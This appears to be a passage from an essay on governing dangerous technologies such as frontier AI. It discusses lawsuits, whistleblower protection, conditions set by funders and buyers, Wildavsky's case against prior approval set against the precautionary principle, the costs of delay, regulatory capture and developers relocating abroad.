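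A lawsuit may still influence a company before any ruling. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The company had other reasons to pause, including the Hugging Face break-in, so the lawsuit may not have been the cause. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

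### Whistleblowers, funders and buyers

Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company is ignoring its own analysis. Since 1978, American law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, engineer George Galatis found that one reactor's operators were moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the plant's licence allowed. When he failed to persuade his managers, he went to the NRC. After the story became public in 1996, the agency examined the whole plant much more closely. All three reactors stayed shut for more than two years, and the oldest never reopened.

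Galatis could show that the company was violating its licence, and the NRC had the power to keep the plant closed. An engineer at an AI company is in a weaker position. California's SB 53 protects employees who raise certain safety concerns, but the engineer may have nothing unlawful to report if the company's framework lets the chief executive accept a risk. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a clear standard and a regulator that can act on reports.

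Funders and buyers can impose conditions without a new licensing law. A public agency that funds the university team could require it to test its model for dangerous uses before publishing the weights, and the team would probably comply if it had no other source of money. A large AI company could more easily refuse and give up a government contract, unless hospitals, banks and other large customers wanted evidence from the same tests. Buyers have good reason to ask whether a product will harm them or their customers, but less reason to pay for protecting strangers from other people's misuse of it.

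### The case against prior approval

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument against prior approval in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover most dangers by trying things, so a society that allows no trial without a guarantee of safety will learn less about safety. It will also keep old dangers that a new drug or power source might have reduced. He thought societies should usually invest in the ability to recover from surprises, and try to prevent harm only when they can predict it well and know what to do about it.

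Supporters of the precautionary principle would act sooner. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require the developer to prove that a technology is safe. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, argued that trial and error is suitable only when errors are likely to be small and people can quickly notice and correct them.

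The two sides are mostly right about different hazards. Wildavsky's argument is strongest when early failures are small and visible and reviewers could learn little from more paperwork, while Goodin's is strongest when the first failure could spread or be permanent, because people may not get a second trial. The rules for recombinant DNA combined both ideas by starting strict and loosening with experience.

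Delay can also cause deaths. If a new technology would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month review would result in 5,000 deaths that the technology would have prevented. If the worst accident would kill 1,000 people, no review could save enough lives to justify the wait. If the worst accident could kill ten million, the review is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of that accident by more than one in 2,000. Nobody can measure such a reduction precisely, but the calculation shows why a long review makes more sense for a possible pandemic virus than for a new tuberculosis test. The case against delay is weaker if regulators can allow the most valuable uses first, for instance by giving vetted hospitals access to a model while they finish reviewing its public release.

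Prior approval can also protect large companies from competition, because they can more easily afford it. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had badly damaged research at smaller American drug companies, while the largest gained sales because they faced fewer competitors. AI companies that ask for regulation may have a similar interest. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed training its next model, it also asked for mandatory checks on AI. The request could be sincere and still benefit Anthropic. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California largely does, but size is a poor guide to danger if a small team can build a hazardous biological model. A better rule would base the exemption on what a model can do, and have public laboratories test small teams' models for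 free.

Finally, developers may move abroad, though clear rules need not drive an industry away. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed rules on recombinant DNA in 1977 and then became one of the world's leading centres for biotechnology, although it also had Harvard and MIT, and its rules did not involve years of waiting. Governments can also require approval before a product is sold to their citizens, wherever the developer is based. But that does not protect those citizens from an engineered virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory or from a model that anyone can download. The concern about relocation is strongest for these hazards, because strict rules in one country could move the work to a place with weaker safeguards without making anyone safer.
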